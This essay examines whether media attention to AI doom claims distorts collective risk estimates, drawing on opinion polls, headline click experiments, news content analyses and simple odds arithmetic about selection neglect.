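# Does Asymmetric Attention to AI Doom Claims Distort Collective Risk Estimates?

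## What would it mean for attention to distort an estimate of AI risk?

Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, researchers, executives and journalists have publicly warned that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe. An AI doom claim is a warning of this kind, whether it concerns human extinction, the loss of human control over AI systems, or economic collapse. A collective risk estimate is a probability that represents a group's view, such as the median answer in a survey, the combined forecast of a tournament, or a belief that economists infer from market prices. Many critics of the warnings suspect an attention asymmetry, meaning that bad news about AI gets more clicks, coverage or reaction than good news that is equally strong evidence. They argue that this makes people too afraid of AI. Their opponents think society is neglecting the danger.

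The claim that attention inflates estimates of AI risk is about as old as the current debate. *How ‘Negativity Bias’ Skews the Conversation About Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a blog post from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, traced fear of AI to individuals' tendency to notice and weigh negative information more than positive. It argued that anxious ancestors survived on the savannah and passed on a wariness that serves people less well in a safe and rich society. This gives a reason to expect some exaggeration but doesn't measure how much. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, by a writer with a book on hostile coverage of technology companies, put more of the blame on newsrooms and on the wealthy donors who fund groups devoted to extinction risk. Its evidence includes a *Guardian* writer's remark that an article on worst-case AI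 scenarios had drawn five times as many readers as its best-case companion.

The argument intensified again in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had already called talk of the end of humanity "complete nonsense", according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). He now suggested that the cybersecurity industry was stoking fear to sell products. On another occasion, TechSpot reported, he said 90% of messaging about AI was gloomy, which sounds more like a figure of speech than a count. Axios noted that Huang sells more chips if the public stays hopeful. The journalist Karl Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, also thought the coverage absurd, but he blamed the technology industry and a press that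 believed it. So people who think doom gets too much attention disagree about why it does.

On the other side, the philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, answered an editorial in *Nature* that had dismissed "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk. He argued that the greater the possible damage, the less likely it needs to be before we take it seriously. He suggested commercial aviation, with roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the risk anyone should accept from a technology that might end the species. By that standard, it hardly matters whether the true probability is 1% or 10%, since both far exceed the limit.

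Price and the American Enterprise Institute could both be right, he about this and the institute about negativity bias, because he is arguing about what deserves action and the institute's post is about what people worry about. Neither argument establishes how likely the catastrophe is.

### Attention, concern, probability and priority

Attention is what people click on, read and hear about, and what newsrooms choose to cover. Concern is how worried people are, and probability is how likely they think the event is. Priority is what they want done about it, given everything else they want done.

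Poll results on AI differ widely depending on whether the pollster asks about concern, likelihood or priority. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about a potential threat from AI to human survival. In the survey behind The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), which covered 3,008 registered voters in May and June, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, and 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. The samples and questions differ, so the gaps between these figures are only approximate, but they suggest that the share of people concerned about AI is a poor guide to the share who consider it a top issue.

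People can become more concerned about a risk without thinking it more probable. Suppose a man puts the chance of AI-caused extinction this century at 5%, and after his first child is born he starts to lie awake worrying about extinction. He has learned nothing new about AI, and his estimate is still 5%. His extra worry is reasonable because he has more to lose. Health psychologists recognize the same difference between worry and estimated probability. *When does risk perception predict protection motivation for health threats?* gives the example of people who fear a brain tumor even though they accept that their odds of having one are extremely low. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2010) argues that strong emotion makes people neglect probabilities and so overreact to frightening risks.

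According to Pew Research Center (2026), the share of American adults who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026, with nearly all of the rise between 2022 and 2023. This is the best-known trend in American opinion on AI, and it is good evidence that the public mood has soured, but it is very little evidence of how likely anyone thinks a catastrophe is. The question is about daily life and sets concern against excitement, so a person could move into the 52% just by becoming less excited about chatbots.

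People's priorities can also diverge from their probability estimates. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked Americans how likely extinction from any cause was this century, and how likely it would have to be to deserve the very highest priority. The median answers were 5% and 30%. When a second group ranked eight public issues, preventing extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. In a later experiment with 1,000 people, half first considered how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be to deserve top priority, which made the larger stakes of extinction plain. Their median threshold for extinction was 9.5%, compared with 20% in the control group. Yet when they divided resources between preventing extinction and ordinary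 problems such as healthcare, they did not favor preventing extinction measurably more than the control group did. People do not seem to set priorities by multiplying the probability of a harm by its size.

Demands for action can also change while attention and expectations stay about the same. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed largely the same people twice, about four months apart. The share who had heard at least a moderate amount about AI went from 78% to 76%, and the share who expected AI to harm the United States over ten years went from 42% to 39%, neither a meaningful change. But opposition to new data centers nearby rose from 49% to 61%.

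For attention to distort risk estimates, lopsided coverage has to change the probability people assign to an AI catastrophe. Critics often take this for granted. If coverage only makes people more anxious, it may distort policy without changing their estimates.

### Kinds of AI doom claim

Huang denied both that AI will end humanity and that it will destroy half of American jobs. These are separate claims, and evidence about one does not necessarily apply to the other. Opinion on the two diverged in YouGov's 2025 polling, where concern about AI ending the human race rose after March while the share of Americans who expected AI to cut jobs in their own industry fell.

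Extinction and loss-of-control claims are about AI systems that escape human direction, but even here speakers mean different things. An essay published by Imagining the Digital Future (2026) describes both a sudden takeover by a rogue system and a gradual loss of human power. Evidence against the first may not be evidence against the second. The informal term p(doom), a person's probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe, loosely covers both.

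Economic-collapse claims are about mass unemployment or a financial crash. Some evidence supports both these claims and extinction claims, since faster progress in AI makes both job losses and loss of control more plausible. Other evidence supports one but weakens the other. If the boom in AI investment turns out to be a bubble because the systems earn less than investors hoped, the economy would suffer badly, but extinction by AI in the next few years would probably become less likely. Anyone who counts every alarming story as evidence for a single "AI risk" would wrongly treat the crash as evidence that extinction is more likely.

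Present harms have already happened, and people can count them. Natasha Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centers and military AI. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) likewise accepts that AI does harm now and thinks the fixation on extinction has made matters worse. Both complaints are about how people divide their attention, and a reader can accept them without lowering any estimate of AI risk. Price replies to such arguments that society can care about near and distant risks at once, and that rules for AI will have to deal with both.

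General questions about how Americans feel about AI combine their judgments of its different effects into a single figure. In the Annenberg surveys, for example, 69% expected AI to damage personal privacy, while 57% expected it to help medical research.

### Odds and likelihood ratios

A small amount of arithmetic makes the idea of distortion precise. Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19. A likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Learning the evidence multiplies the odds by that ratio:

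$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence if true})}{P(\text{evidence if false})}$$

Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of extinction from AI at 5%, and then a researcher at a leading company quits with a public warning. Suppose also that this particular researcher had a 30% chance of doing so if the danger is real and a 10% chance if it is not. (The numbers are invented.) The likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds rise from 1:19 to 3:19, and the probability rises to 3/22, or about 14%.

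But the forecaster did not pick that researcher in advance. Thousands of people work at these companies, and the press will carry the warning of whichever one quits, so the forecaster has learned only that at least one person resigned in alarm this year. The chance of that might be 95% if the danger is real and 85% if it is not. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.1, which raises the probability from 5% to 5.6%. If the researcher also revealed some new fact about the systems, that fact has a likelihood ratio of its own.

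The gap between 14% and 5.6% is the distortion caused by attention. It comes from selection neglect, which means treating the reports one sees as a fair sample of what happened. Anyone who discounts warnings for this reason should also count their absence as evidence against the danger. A year with no alarmed resignations would have had a 5% chance if the danger is real and a 15% chance if it is not. That ratio of one third should lower the forecaster's estimate from 5% to 1.7%. A year without such a resignation is therefore much stronger evidence than a year with one, but it goes unreported.

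Attention distorts an estimate when people reach a different probability than they would if they accounted for how each report came to them. This definition does not require knowing the true risk, and it leaves open whether the final estimate is too high. If secrecy inside companies hides much of the bad evidence, the public might overreact to the evidence it sees and still underestimate the risk.

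### Calibration and its substitutes

The usual way to judge probabilities is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. If a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on a hundred days, it should rain on about ten of them, but we can learn almost nothing about the forecaster's calibration from a single day.

A forecast of human extinction this century can be checked against at most one outcome. If one forecaster puts the risk at 1%, another puts it at 10%, and humanity survives the century, the first will have given that outcome a probability of 99% and the second 90%, so the result favors the first by a ratio of only 1.1. If extinction does occur, nobody will be left to check the forecasts. Claims about economic collapse are easier to check because recessions and market crashes recur, although a collapse caused by AI would still be the first of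 its kind.

Researchers have to fall back on indirect tests:

- Forecasters who misjudge AI over the next year or two have earned less trust about the next fifty.
- A person with a settled probability should give roughly the same number however the interviewer words the question.
- If anyone can predict which way a forecast will drift, the forecaster should have moved it already.
- When two groups with the same evidence disagree widely, at least one of them has probably weighed it badly.

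Each test is hard to apply to AI risk. On short-run accuracy, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites an experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which both AI experts and superforecasters, people with a proven record in short-term forecasting, underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. But forecasters who underestimate what AI can do may not underestimate the harm it will cause, and extending track records to distant questions remains an open problem.

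*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold depending on how the researchers asked. The low estimates came when the question included example odds of rare events. It would be hard to detect the effect of headlines on estimates that depend so heavily on wording. Answers to questions about mood are more consistent. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found that wording changed the percentages but never the overall lean.

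Comparing groups shows that they disagree, but not which group is right. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a tournament in which 170 superforecasters and subject experts typically spent dozens of hours on questions about existential risk, and the two groups still differed substantially on biological catastrophe. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned. Learning about the danger may raise people's estimates, or people who are already worried may choose to read about it.

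Drift looks like the most promising test for one-sided attention, and Kestin and Soares (2026) give a small example in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. They polled the audience at a Harvard event where Soares argued that advanced AI threatens extinction and Kestin put counterarguments to him. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 61% did not change their probability. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine moved up and none moved down, and the average increase across all 15 was 12 percentage points. If moves up and down were equally likely, the chance that all nine would be upward is 1 in 512, which is the source of the paper's likelihood ratio of 512 to 1.

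That looks like predictable drift, since anyone could have guessed which way a talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would lean. But the calculation treats the nine changes as independent, and all nine people heard the same talk. If its arguments were better than they had expected, all nine were right to raise their estimates. Some may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who was an author of the study. A fair test would follow the same people through many events, including some where speakers argued the other way.

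## Do people pay more attention to bad news than to good news?

Most studies find that people pay more attention to bad news than to good news. But the difference is often small and varies a lot from person to person, and the largest set of headline experiments found no difference on average.

### Headline experiments

The best-known evidence comes from Upworthy, a website known for headlines designed to get clicks. Its editors wrote several headlines for the same story, showed them to visitors at random and counted the clicks. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, obtained 22,743 of these experiments, run between January 2013 and April 2015, with about 105,000 headline variants and 5.7 million clicks. They discarded tests in which the headline never changed, which left 12,448, and used a standard dictionary to count the positive and negative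 words in each headline. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

These are relative changes. The average click rate was 1.39%, so one more negative word would raise a typical headline's rate to about 1.42%, or three extra clicks for every 10,000 times the site showed it. The *Guardian* writer described a far bigger difference, with the worst-case AI article drawing five times as many readers as its best-case companion. At 2.3% per word, a fivefold difference would take about 71 extra negative words.

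Something other than gloomy vocabulary must have drawn those readers, but the Upworthy data can't show what it was. All the headlines in a test belonged to the same story, so Robertson and colleagues measured the effect of describing a story negatively, not whether people would rather read about a disaster or a success. Their result suggests how much an editor gains by putting "terrifying" in a headline about a new AI system, but not whether a story about AI catastrophe gets more readers than one about an AI-designed drug.

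Counting words is also a crude way to measure tone. The second most common "positive" word in the data was "pretty", which can just mean "fairly". Word counts mostly miss the reasons some headlines did much better than others. In one of the paper's examples, two headlines for the same story had click rates of 0.92% and 0.21%.

The Upworthy results for particular emotions are hard to use as an explanation for the appeal of AI doom. Before they saw the main data, the researchers predicted that words associated with anger, fear and sadness would all raise click rates. Sadness words raised them slightly, anger words had no clear effect, and fear words lowered them by about as much as sadness words raised them. Warnings of human extinction are usually more frightening than sad. Claims about economic collapse fit the data better, since negative words had their strongest effect in stories about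 government and the economy.

Matias (2024), who helped publish the archive, also reported that in some tests a caching fault had probably shown every visitor the same headline for a while before switching to the next, instead of assigning headlines visitor by visitor. In *Correction to: The Upworthy Research Archive*, Matias, Munger and colleagues put the number of suspect tests at 7,004, or 22% of the total. Robertson and colleagues repeated their analysis without those tests and got nearly identical results, so the fault is not a good reason to dismiss their findings.

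Negativity about other groups seems to attract more clicks than negativity in general. *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption* (Rasmussen et al., 2025) analyzed 43,932 headlines from the same archive. Negative language alone raised the click rate by 4.3%, language about group identity alone by 5.9%, and the two together by 9.9%, close to the sum. Negativity about a group the readers did not belong to raised it by 14.1%, compared with 1.6% for negativity about their own group. If that pattern holds, a headline about reckless technology billionaires should get more clicks than one about a danger to everybody.

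All of this comes from one website, which specialized in clickbait and whose headlines became less effective over the period. But *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online*, a preprint, reports that negative language had no effect on average across more than 150,000 randomized headline tests on 398 news platforms. The effect differed sharply between platforms, and neither their content nor their structure explained why. Five further experiments, with 8,369 participants, suggest that the effect depends on why people are reading. People looking for credible information tended to see negative language as an attempt to manipulate them, and they engaged less. For people reading for enjoyment, the same language could make a headline more appealing.

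Upworthy's visitors were probably more like the second group. If so, the 2.3% figure may be accurate for them but a poor guide to how people choose among serious articles about AI risk.

### Differences between people

The political scientist Stuart Soroka, with Patrick Fournier and Lilach Nir, looked for negativity bias in people's physical reactions to news. In their 2019 study, 1,156 people in 17 countries watched seven BBC World News stories while finger sensors recorded their pulse and skin conductance, a measure of arousal. On average, people reacted more strongly to the negative stories. But the University of Michigan's *News consumers differ widely in their preferences for negative or positive content* emphasized how much individuals varied, and the researchers concluded that positive news also has a large audience.

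The average effect on skin conductance was small, and it was statistically significant in only nine of the 17 countries. *Replicating and Extending Soroka, Fournier, and Nir* (Dubèl, Schumacher and colleagues, 2024) repeated part of the experiment with 97 people in the Netherlands. Participants watched two of the original negative clips, about a fire in a Peruvian town and food shortages in Niger, and two positive ones, about zoo gorillas returning to the wild and an 11-year-old who makes animated films. Skin conductance again rose with negativity, but by less than half as much as in the original study, and the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.325). The estimate was also too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the original.

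Participants rated the positive clips as more arousing, at 6.45 on a nine-point scale against 4.76 for the negative clips. But they frowned more at the negative clips, according to sensors above the eyebrow, and said those clips made them feel worse. Bad news clearly upset these viewers, but it may not have held their attention better than good news did.

In a third experiment, reported in *The Paradox of Negative News*, participants scrolled through a simulated social media feed. They were more likely to engage with negative news at first, but this advantage faded after a few seconds, and positive news held their interest better. This suggests that timing matters, and a headline test records only the initial response.

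The differences between people also seem to last. *Negativity Biases Online* (Noh and Soroka, 2025) followed roughly 25,000 users of the news app SmartNews for six months and found that some were consistently more drawn to negative stories than others. *Consumer Demand for Cynical and Negative News Frames* (Trussler and Soroka) found in a laboratory experiment that participants interested in politics were more likely to pick negative stories, and that people's choices did not match their stated preferences. An average bias close to zero could therefore hide a minority who are strongly drawn to bad news. If those people also read the most, newsrooms that watch their traffic will see more demand for bad news than a survey of the whole public would suggest.

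### Economic news

It is hard to match a good story about a new AI system with an equally bad one. Economic news is easier to compare because researchers can check it against official statistics. Soroka's 2006 study of Britain did this and found that both the media and public opinion responded more to bad economic news than to good.

The press and the public may not be overreacting when they respond more to bad news than to good news. Gambetti, Maffei-Faccioli and Zoi (2023) found that three major American newspapers' coverage of unemployment responded more to bad shocks than to good ones. But the bad shocks also had a larger effect on unemployment itself, and this accounted for the entire difference in coverage. Bad news also shifted people's expectations more than good news did, and consumers changed their spending only in response to bad news. The economists' explanation is that bad news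 was more informative.

Unequal reactions are a bias only when the good and bad news are equally strong evidence. A bank failure gives depositors more information than another ordinary day at the bank, so they are right to react to it more. Most studies of clicks and arousal do not measure how informative each story is, so they can show that people prefer bad news but not that people give it too much weight.

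The direction of the asymmetry can also depend on the medium. *Negativity and Positivity Biases in Economic News Coverage* compared how the tone of newspaper coverage and Twitter posts responded to changes in the American unemployment rate from 2008 to 2014. Newspapers responded more strongly when unemployment rose, while Twitter posts responded more strongly when it fell.

### Sharing

The evidence on sharing is more contradictory. Jonah Berger and Katherine Milkman found in 2012 that positive articles in *The New York Times* were more likely to make the paper's most-emailed list. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (Watson, van der Linden and colleagues, 2024) cites this among several results that go against negativity bias. In a sample of Dutch news articles, positivity predicted shares on Facebook and Twitter better than negativity did. During election campaigns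 in Albania and Kosovo, negative Facebook posts from news media got fewer reposts, reactions and comments.

Watson and colleagues themselves found strong evidence of the opposite. They collected 95,282 articles published between 2019 and 2021 by the *Daily Mail*, *The Guardian*, *The New York Times* and the *New York Post*, and counted the Facebook and Twitter posts that linked to them. Negative articles got 91% more posts than comparable articles that were not negative. The gap was 98% on Facebook and 34% on Twitter, so the researchers wondered whether Facebook's algorithms promote negative articles more than Twitter's do.

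The 91% and Upworthy's 2.3% measure different things. Upworthy's figure is the effect of a single word in a headline, while the 91% comes from comparing whole articles about different events, without random assignment. The effect remained after the researchers adjusted for topic and other characteristics of the articles, but negative articles may still have reported more important events, especially in a period that included the COVID-19 pandemic. The 91% therefore probably overstates how much people share an article because it is negative.

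People also share news for different reasons than they read it. Robertson and colleagues note that sharing, unlike clicking, is public and can signal loyalty to a group or protect a reputation. They suggest this may be why earlier studies linked fear and anger to sharing, even though fear reduced clicks on Upworthy. A frightening AI headline could therefore spread widely among people who never open the article.

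### From attention to beliefs

Suppose a website shows a reader equal numbers of good and bad stories about AI, with one negative word in every bad headline and one positive word in every good one. If Upworthy's figures apply, about 50.8% of the stories the reader opens will be bad. Suppose the reader initially believes catastrophe has a 5% probability, and each bad story they open multiplies the odds by 1.1 while each good one divides them by 1.1. (The 5% and the 1.1 are invented.) The slight surplus of bad stories will raise the reader's estimate to 5.8% after 100 opened stories and to about 20% after 1,000.

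Even a tiny preference for bad news could greatly distort a reader's estimate of AI risk, but only if the reader treats every story as new evidence. Most articles about AI repeat the same few developments, and a reader who realizes this will change their estimate much less.

The calculation also covers only the stories that people open. At a click rate of 1.39%, nearly 99 of every 100 headline displays end without a click, though the person may well have read the headline. What those people learn depends more on which headlines editors and algorithms show them than on their own preference for bad news.

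Andersen and Shehata (2025) tested this more directly in *Challenging the Spiral of Negativity* by tracking people's beliefs over time as they repeatedly chose between positively and negatively framed news stories about Swedish schools. Participants preferred positive news overall, although those who already had a low opinion of the schools were more likely to choose negative stories. Reading either kind made people's beliefs more positive. Andersen and Shehata infer that the information in the stories mattered more than the framing.

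This is good evidence that gloomy coverage doesn't always make people gloomier, but it may not apply to AI catastrophe. Many Swedes have attended a Swedish school or have a child in one, so they can compare the news with their own experience. Nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe, so readers may depend more on how journalists describe it.

Negativity can also affect how much people believe a claim once they have read it. *Trusting the Facts* (Lindgren, Lindholm and colleagues, 2022) confirmed in a survey experiment the earlier finding that people judge statistics to be truer when the wording is negative. But *Credibility and shareworthiness of negative news* (2024), an experiment with 696 people, found that readers considered negative news more credible only under certain conditions. If AI doom claims meet those conditions, they could raise risk estimates even among readers who see as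 much good news as bad, and this effect would not appear in click rates.

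## Is news about AI tilted towards doom?

News about AI is fairly negative in North America and mostly positive or neutral elsewhere, but only a few percent of it mentions human extinction. These findings come from content analyses, in which researchers classify large numbers of articles by tone or subject. The analyses all end before September 2026, when extinction warnings suddenly reached a mass audience, so coverage may have changed since.

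### AI news compared with other news

Newspapers report a lot of bad news about everything, so researchers have to compare AI articles with articles on other subjects to find out whether journalists are especially gloomy about AI. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) makes this comparison using 12,924 English-language articles from 12 news organizations in North America, China, India and the Middle East, published between January 2022 and September 2024. Of these, 8,924 were about AI. The other 4,000 had turned up in a search for AI but were mainly about something else. Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, labeled every article positive, neutral or negative. In North America, 33.1% of the AI articles were negative, compared with 40.8% of the others.

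Judging by both figures, the four North American papers in the sample (*The Wall Street Journal*, *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and Canada's *Globe and Mail*) seem to have been no harder on AI than on their other subjects. The first figure alone would look like evidence that the press is hostile to AI.

Coverage of AI wasn't much more favorable either. The AI articles were less often negative mainly because they were more often neutral. The paper's regression coefficients imply that about 25% of the North American AI articles were positive, against 29% of the others. They also imply 1.3 negative articles for every positive one about AI and 1.4 for other subjects, a difference that isn't statistically significant.

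The comparison is rough, though. The 4,000 other articles all matched the search terms, so they are not a random sample of the news. The instructions to the language models are a bigger problem. The versions in the paper's appendix are for rating how a story represents AI, with no separate version for stories about something else. For an article about a murder trial, a model might have answered "neutral" or given the tone of the trial.

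In outlets outside North America, only 13% to 15% of AI articles were negative, and the coefficients imply that more than half were positive. These outlets include *China Daily*, which the Chinese state controls, so they are a questionable standard for balanced coverage.

The language models also wrote a one-sentence moral for each story and reduced that moral to a few keywords. Piper and Pearman counted an AI article as cautionary if its keywords included any of 13 words, such as risk, safety, privacy, fairness and trust. North American AI articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely to be cautionary than those from other regions. Adjusting for each article's sentiment reduced the gap to 5.0 points. Piper and Pearman infer that the extra caution mostly reflects the general negativity of North American news rather than a special worry about AI.

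The adjustment is weak evidence for that. If the sentiment labels record how an article portrays AI, then articles with the same label should have similar morals, whatever the journalist's reason for portraying AI that way. The gap would therefore also shrink for a newspaper that was negative about AI but positive about everything else. The comparison articles are better evidence, because North American papers were more negative in those too, at 40.8% against 14.9% to 24.5% in the other regions.

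The cautionary category also has little to do with catastrophe. A story about a hospital that protects its patients' data could count as cautionary, because privacy is on the list.

If bad events are more likely to become news in every field, a press that treats AI like any other subject can still distort estimates of AI risk, because readers may not account for how the news was selected (selection neglect). To detect this selection, researchers would need an independent record of what happened in AI, and none of these content analyses uses one.

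### Other measurements of tone

Studies of other material give quite different results. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*, an analysis of headlines from August 2024 to July 2025, rated 18.3% as positive and only 5.1% as negative. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026), a report from the media-analysis company CARMA, rated 47% of coverage in the first half of 2026 as positive and 28% as negative.

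Several studies suggest that coverage has become more negative over time. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) found that news sites associated AI more closely with danger in the six months after ChatGPT's launch than in the six months before. *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)* (Paluch, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, found that the tone of American coverage declined slightly over those years, although it had predicted an improvement.

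Before ChatGPT, elite American newspapers leaned a little towards the benefits of AI. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) found that only a few articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and just five of 208 mentioned fears of massive job losses. The most common complaint was that AI did not work very well. The study covers the year to June 2022, so its results are now mainly of historical interest.

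| Study | Material | Period | Coding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek and colleagues | 208 articles, three US newspapers | July 2021 to June 2022 | Three graduate students | 46% mainly benefits, 37% mainly costs |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | 5,846 articles, 18 popular free news sites | May 2022 to May 2023 | Software that tags the situation each sentence describes | More talk of danger after ChatGPT |
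| Piper and Pearman | 8,924 AI articles, 12 outlets | January 2022 to September 2024 | Two language models | 33.1% negative in North America, 13% to 15% elsewhere |
| Paluch | 14,752 articles, 14 US outlets | 2018 to 2024 | Word counts | Slightly more negative tone, more hopeful language about the future |
| *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* | 20,581 headlines | August 2024 to July 2025 | Sentiment analysis | 18.3% positive, 5.1% negative |
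| Sanchis | 6,006 articles, 500 outlets | January to June 2026 | CARMA's ratings | 47% positive, 28% negative |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the text that researchers classified. A headline announcing a company's new model has no obvious tone, but the article underneath may quote several critics. That may be why about 77% of the headlines in *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* were neither positive nor negative. Two of the five main themes in that study were about stocks and market growth, and news about AI stocks was good for much of the period.

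Region matters just as much. Pooling Piper and Pearman's four regions would give about 46% positive and 20% negative AI articles, fairly close to CARMA's worldwide figures, but the North American newspapers in the same data lean negative. Piper and Pearman also cite a 12-country comparison by Ittefaq and colleagues (2025), which found North American news more negative than news from other regions. Whether a study finds the media positive or negative about AI may therefore depend on the regional mix of its sample, such as how many Indian newspapers it includes.

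The coding methods also measure different things. Paluch's software compares the number of positive and negative words, so an article about an AI system that detects deadly tumors could score as negative even though it reports good news. A human coder or a language model would probably classify the article as favorable to AI.

CARMA's figures show the steepest decline, with the negative share more than doubling from 13% in 2025 and the positive share falling from 57%. CARMA sells this kind of analysis to companies that want to manage their reputations, and it changed its sample between the two years. The 2025 figures probably come from CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, which covered 12,000 articles from 37 markets. The 2026 sample had half as many articles from 45 markets. The decline is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

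AI doom claims are about the future, and coverage of the future has been more hopeful than coverage of the present. In Paluch's data, language about the future became more positive between 2018 and 2024 even as the overall tone became less positive, with centrist outlets leading the change. Vicsek and colleagues found that articles discussing the future were more favorable to AI than articles only about the present. A newspaper can run many stories about biased algorithms and copyright lawsuits while also publishing optimistic predictions about AI.

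### Who gets quoted

An article's tone is closely related to whom the journalist quotes. In Vicsek and colleagues' sample, 71% of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion emphasized its benefits, compared with 12% of the articles that quoted no such people. The tone could partly determine the choice of sources, since a journalist writing about a failure will look for critics.

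In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen reviewed research that mostly predates the boom in generative AI and concluded that industry sources tend to lead reporting on AI. In British coverage in 2018, for example, nearly 60% of AI articles centered on industry products, initiatives or announcements. Nielsen also mentions the opposite complaint, from the independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, that journalists give prominence to extinction because frightening stories sell. Both can be true, since news outlets that usually repeat companies' announcements can still occasionally give prominence to frightening stories.

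According to Sanchis, chief executives still made up almost half of the commentators in AI coverage in early 2026, and the coverage they generated was the most positive. But in newspapers from 2021 and 2022, 56% of the articles that quoted a former employee of a company emphasized the costs of AI, compared with 30% of those that quoted someone still in business. The 56% figure is imprecise because only 32 articles quoted a former employee, but it suggests that resignations like Coxon's lead to unusually negative stories.

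### How much coverage is about extinction

Most negative news coverage of AI is about something other than extinction. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used GPT-4o to summarize the negative effects of AI reported in 42,853 articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. GPT-4o found at least one negative effect in 16,312 articles. Of these, 7.24% raised existential risk, a category that includes human extinction, loss of control and AI that acts against human interests.

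That is about 2.8% of the AI articles in the sample. Someone who read three AI articles a week would come across existential risk about four times a year. This is a count of mentions, so an article that quoted a warning to dismiss it could count as much as one that endorsed it.

Existential risk ranked fifth of six categories. Societal risks appeared in 50.6% of the articles that reported harm, followed by legal risks (32.9%), cognitive risks such as overreliance on AI (14.2%) and content safety (8.3%). Only environmental risks (1.9%) ranked lower than existential risk. The exact rank doesn't mean much, because Allaham and colleagues started with 12 categories and kept the six that GPT-4o was best at recognizing. But economic risks, which include harms milder than economic collapse, such as job losses and financial instability, appeared in about 25% of the articles, 3.5 times as many as existential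 risk.

The amount of "AI safety" coverage also depends on how researchers define the category. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), the same three researchers classified articles from six countries using a different list of risks. Of the American articles that reported harm, 20.0% dealt with the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. The earlier study had put existential risk at 6.7% in North America. The larger figure includes both the end of humanity and ordinary faults, such as a chatbot whose guardrails break easily. Citing it as the share of coverage about doom would exaggerate that share, perhaps threefold.

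Within this broad category, right-leaning American outlets concentrated on extinction and loss of control, while left-leaning ones wrote more about unreliable systems. The international study found a similar but modest difference. Existential risk appeared in 9.1% of right-leaning outlets' articles about AI's harms and 6.8% of left-leaning outlets' articles.

No published study seems to have measured how much of the 2026 news about AI concerned extinction. Sanchis comes closest. CARMA tracks 16 narratives about AI, and "AI as an existential threat" was not among the top four in the first half of the year. Those were AI as a productivity miracle, the need for guardrails, AI as a trusted partner, and the arms race. Sanchis also reports that the loss of human oversight was the dominant concern in 2025, and that media attention then moved to cybercrime, misinformation, surveillance and autonomous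 weapons. If that is right, the press became more negative about AI in early 2026 while paying less attention to loss of control.

A small share of the news can still be a large number of articles. Ryazanov and colleagues found about ten times as much AI coverage in the six months after ChatGPT's launch as in the six months before. They collected the articles through Google, which may favor recent pages, so the true increase could be smaller. But even if existential risk's share of AI coverage had stayed the same, a tenfold increase would have given readers ten times as many articles about it. People who judge a danger by how many warnings they remember would respond to the number of articles, whatever their share of the coverage.

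### What people watch

Newspaper coverage is a poor guide to what people see. Many Americans get their impressions of AI from short videos. *Memes > Doom*, an article in the newsletter Free Systems, analyzed about 25,000 of these videos, which appeared on YouTube and TikTok in 2026 and had more than 2 billion views in total. Language models sorted them into "adopters", which embrace AI, and "resisters", which object to it. Adopters outnumbered resisters by about three to one.

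Existential risk made up 8% of the resisters' content when weighted by views, behind creative theft (22%), deepfakes and misinformation (19%), job losses (13%) and general hatred of AI (13%). If the three-to-one ratio also holds for views, existential risk received about 2% of the total.

Scientific breakthroughs, the most ambitious kind of good news, were even rarer, at 1% of the adopters' content and so less than 1% of all content. Viewers therefore saw two or three times as much about AI ending humanity as about AI advancing science. Critics of doom claims complain about this kind of attention asymmetry, but both subjects were tiny compared with memes and visual effects, which made up 43% of the adopters' content.

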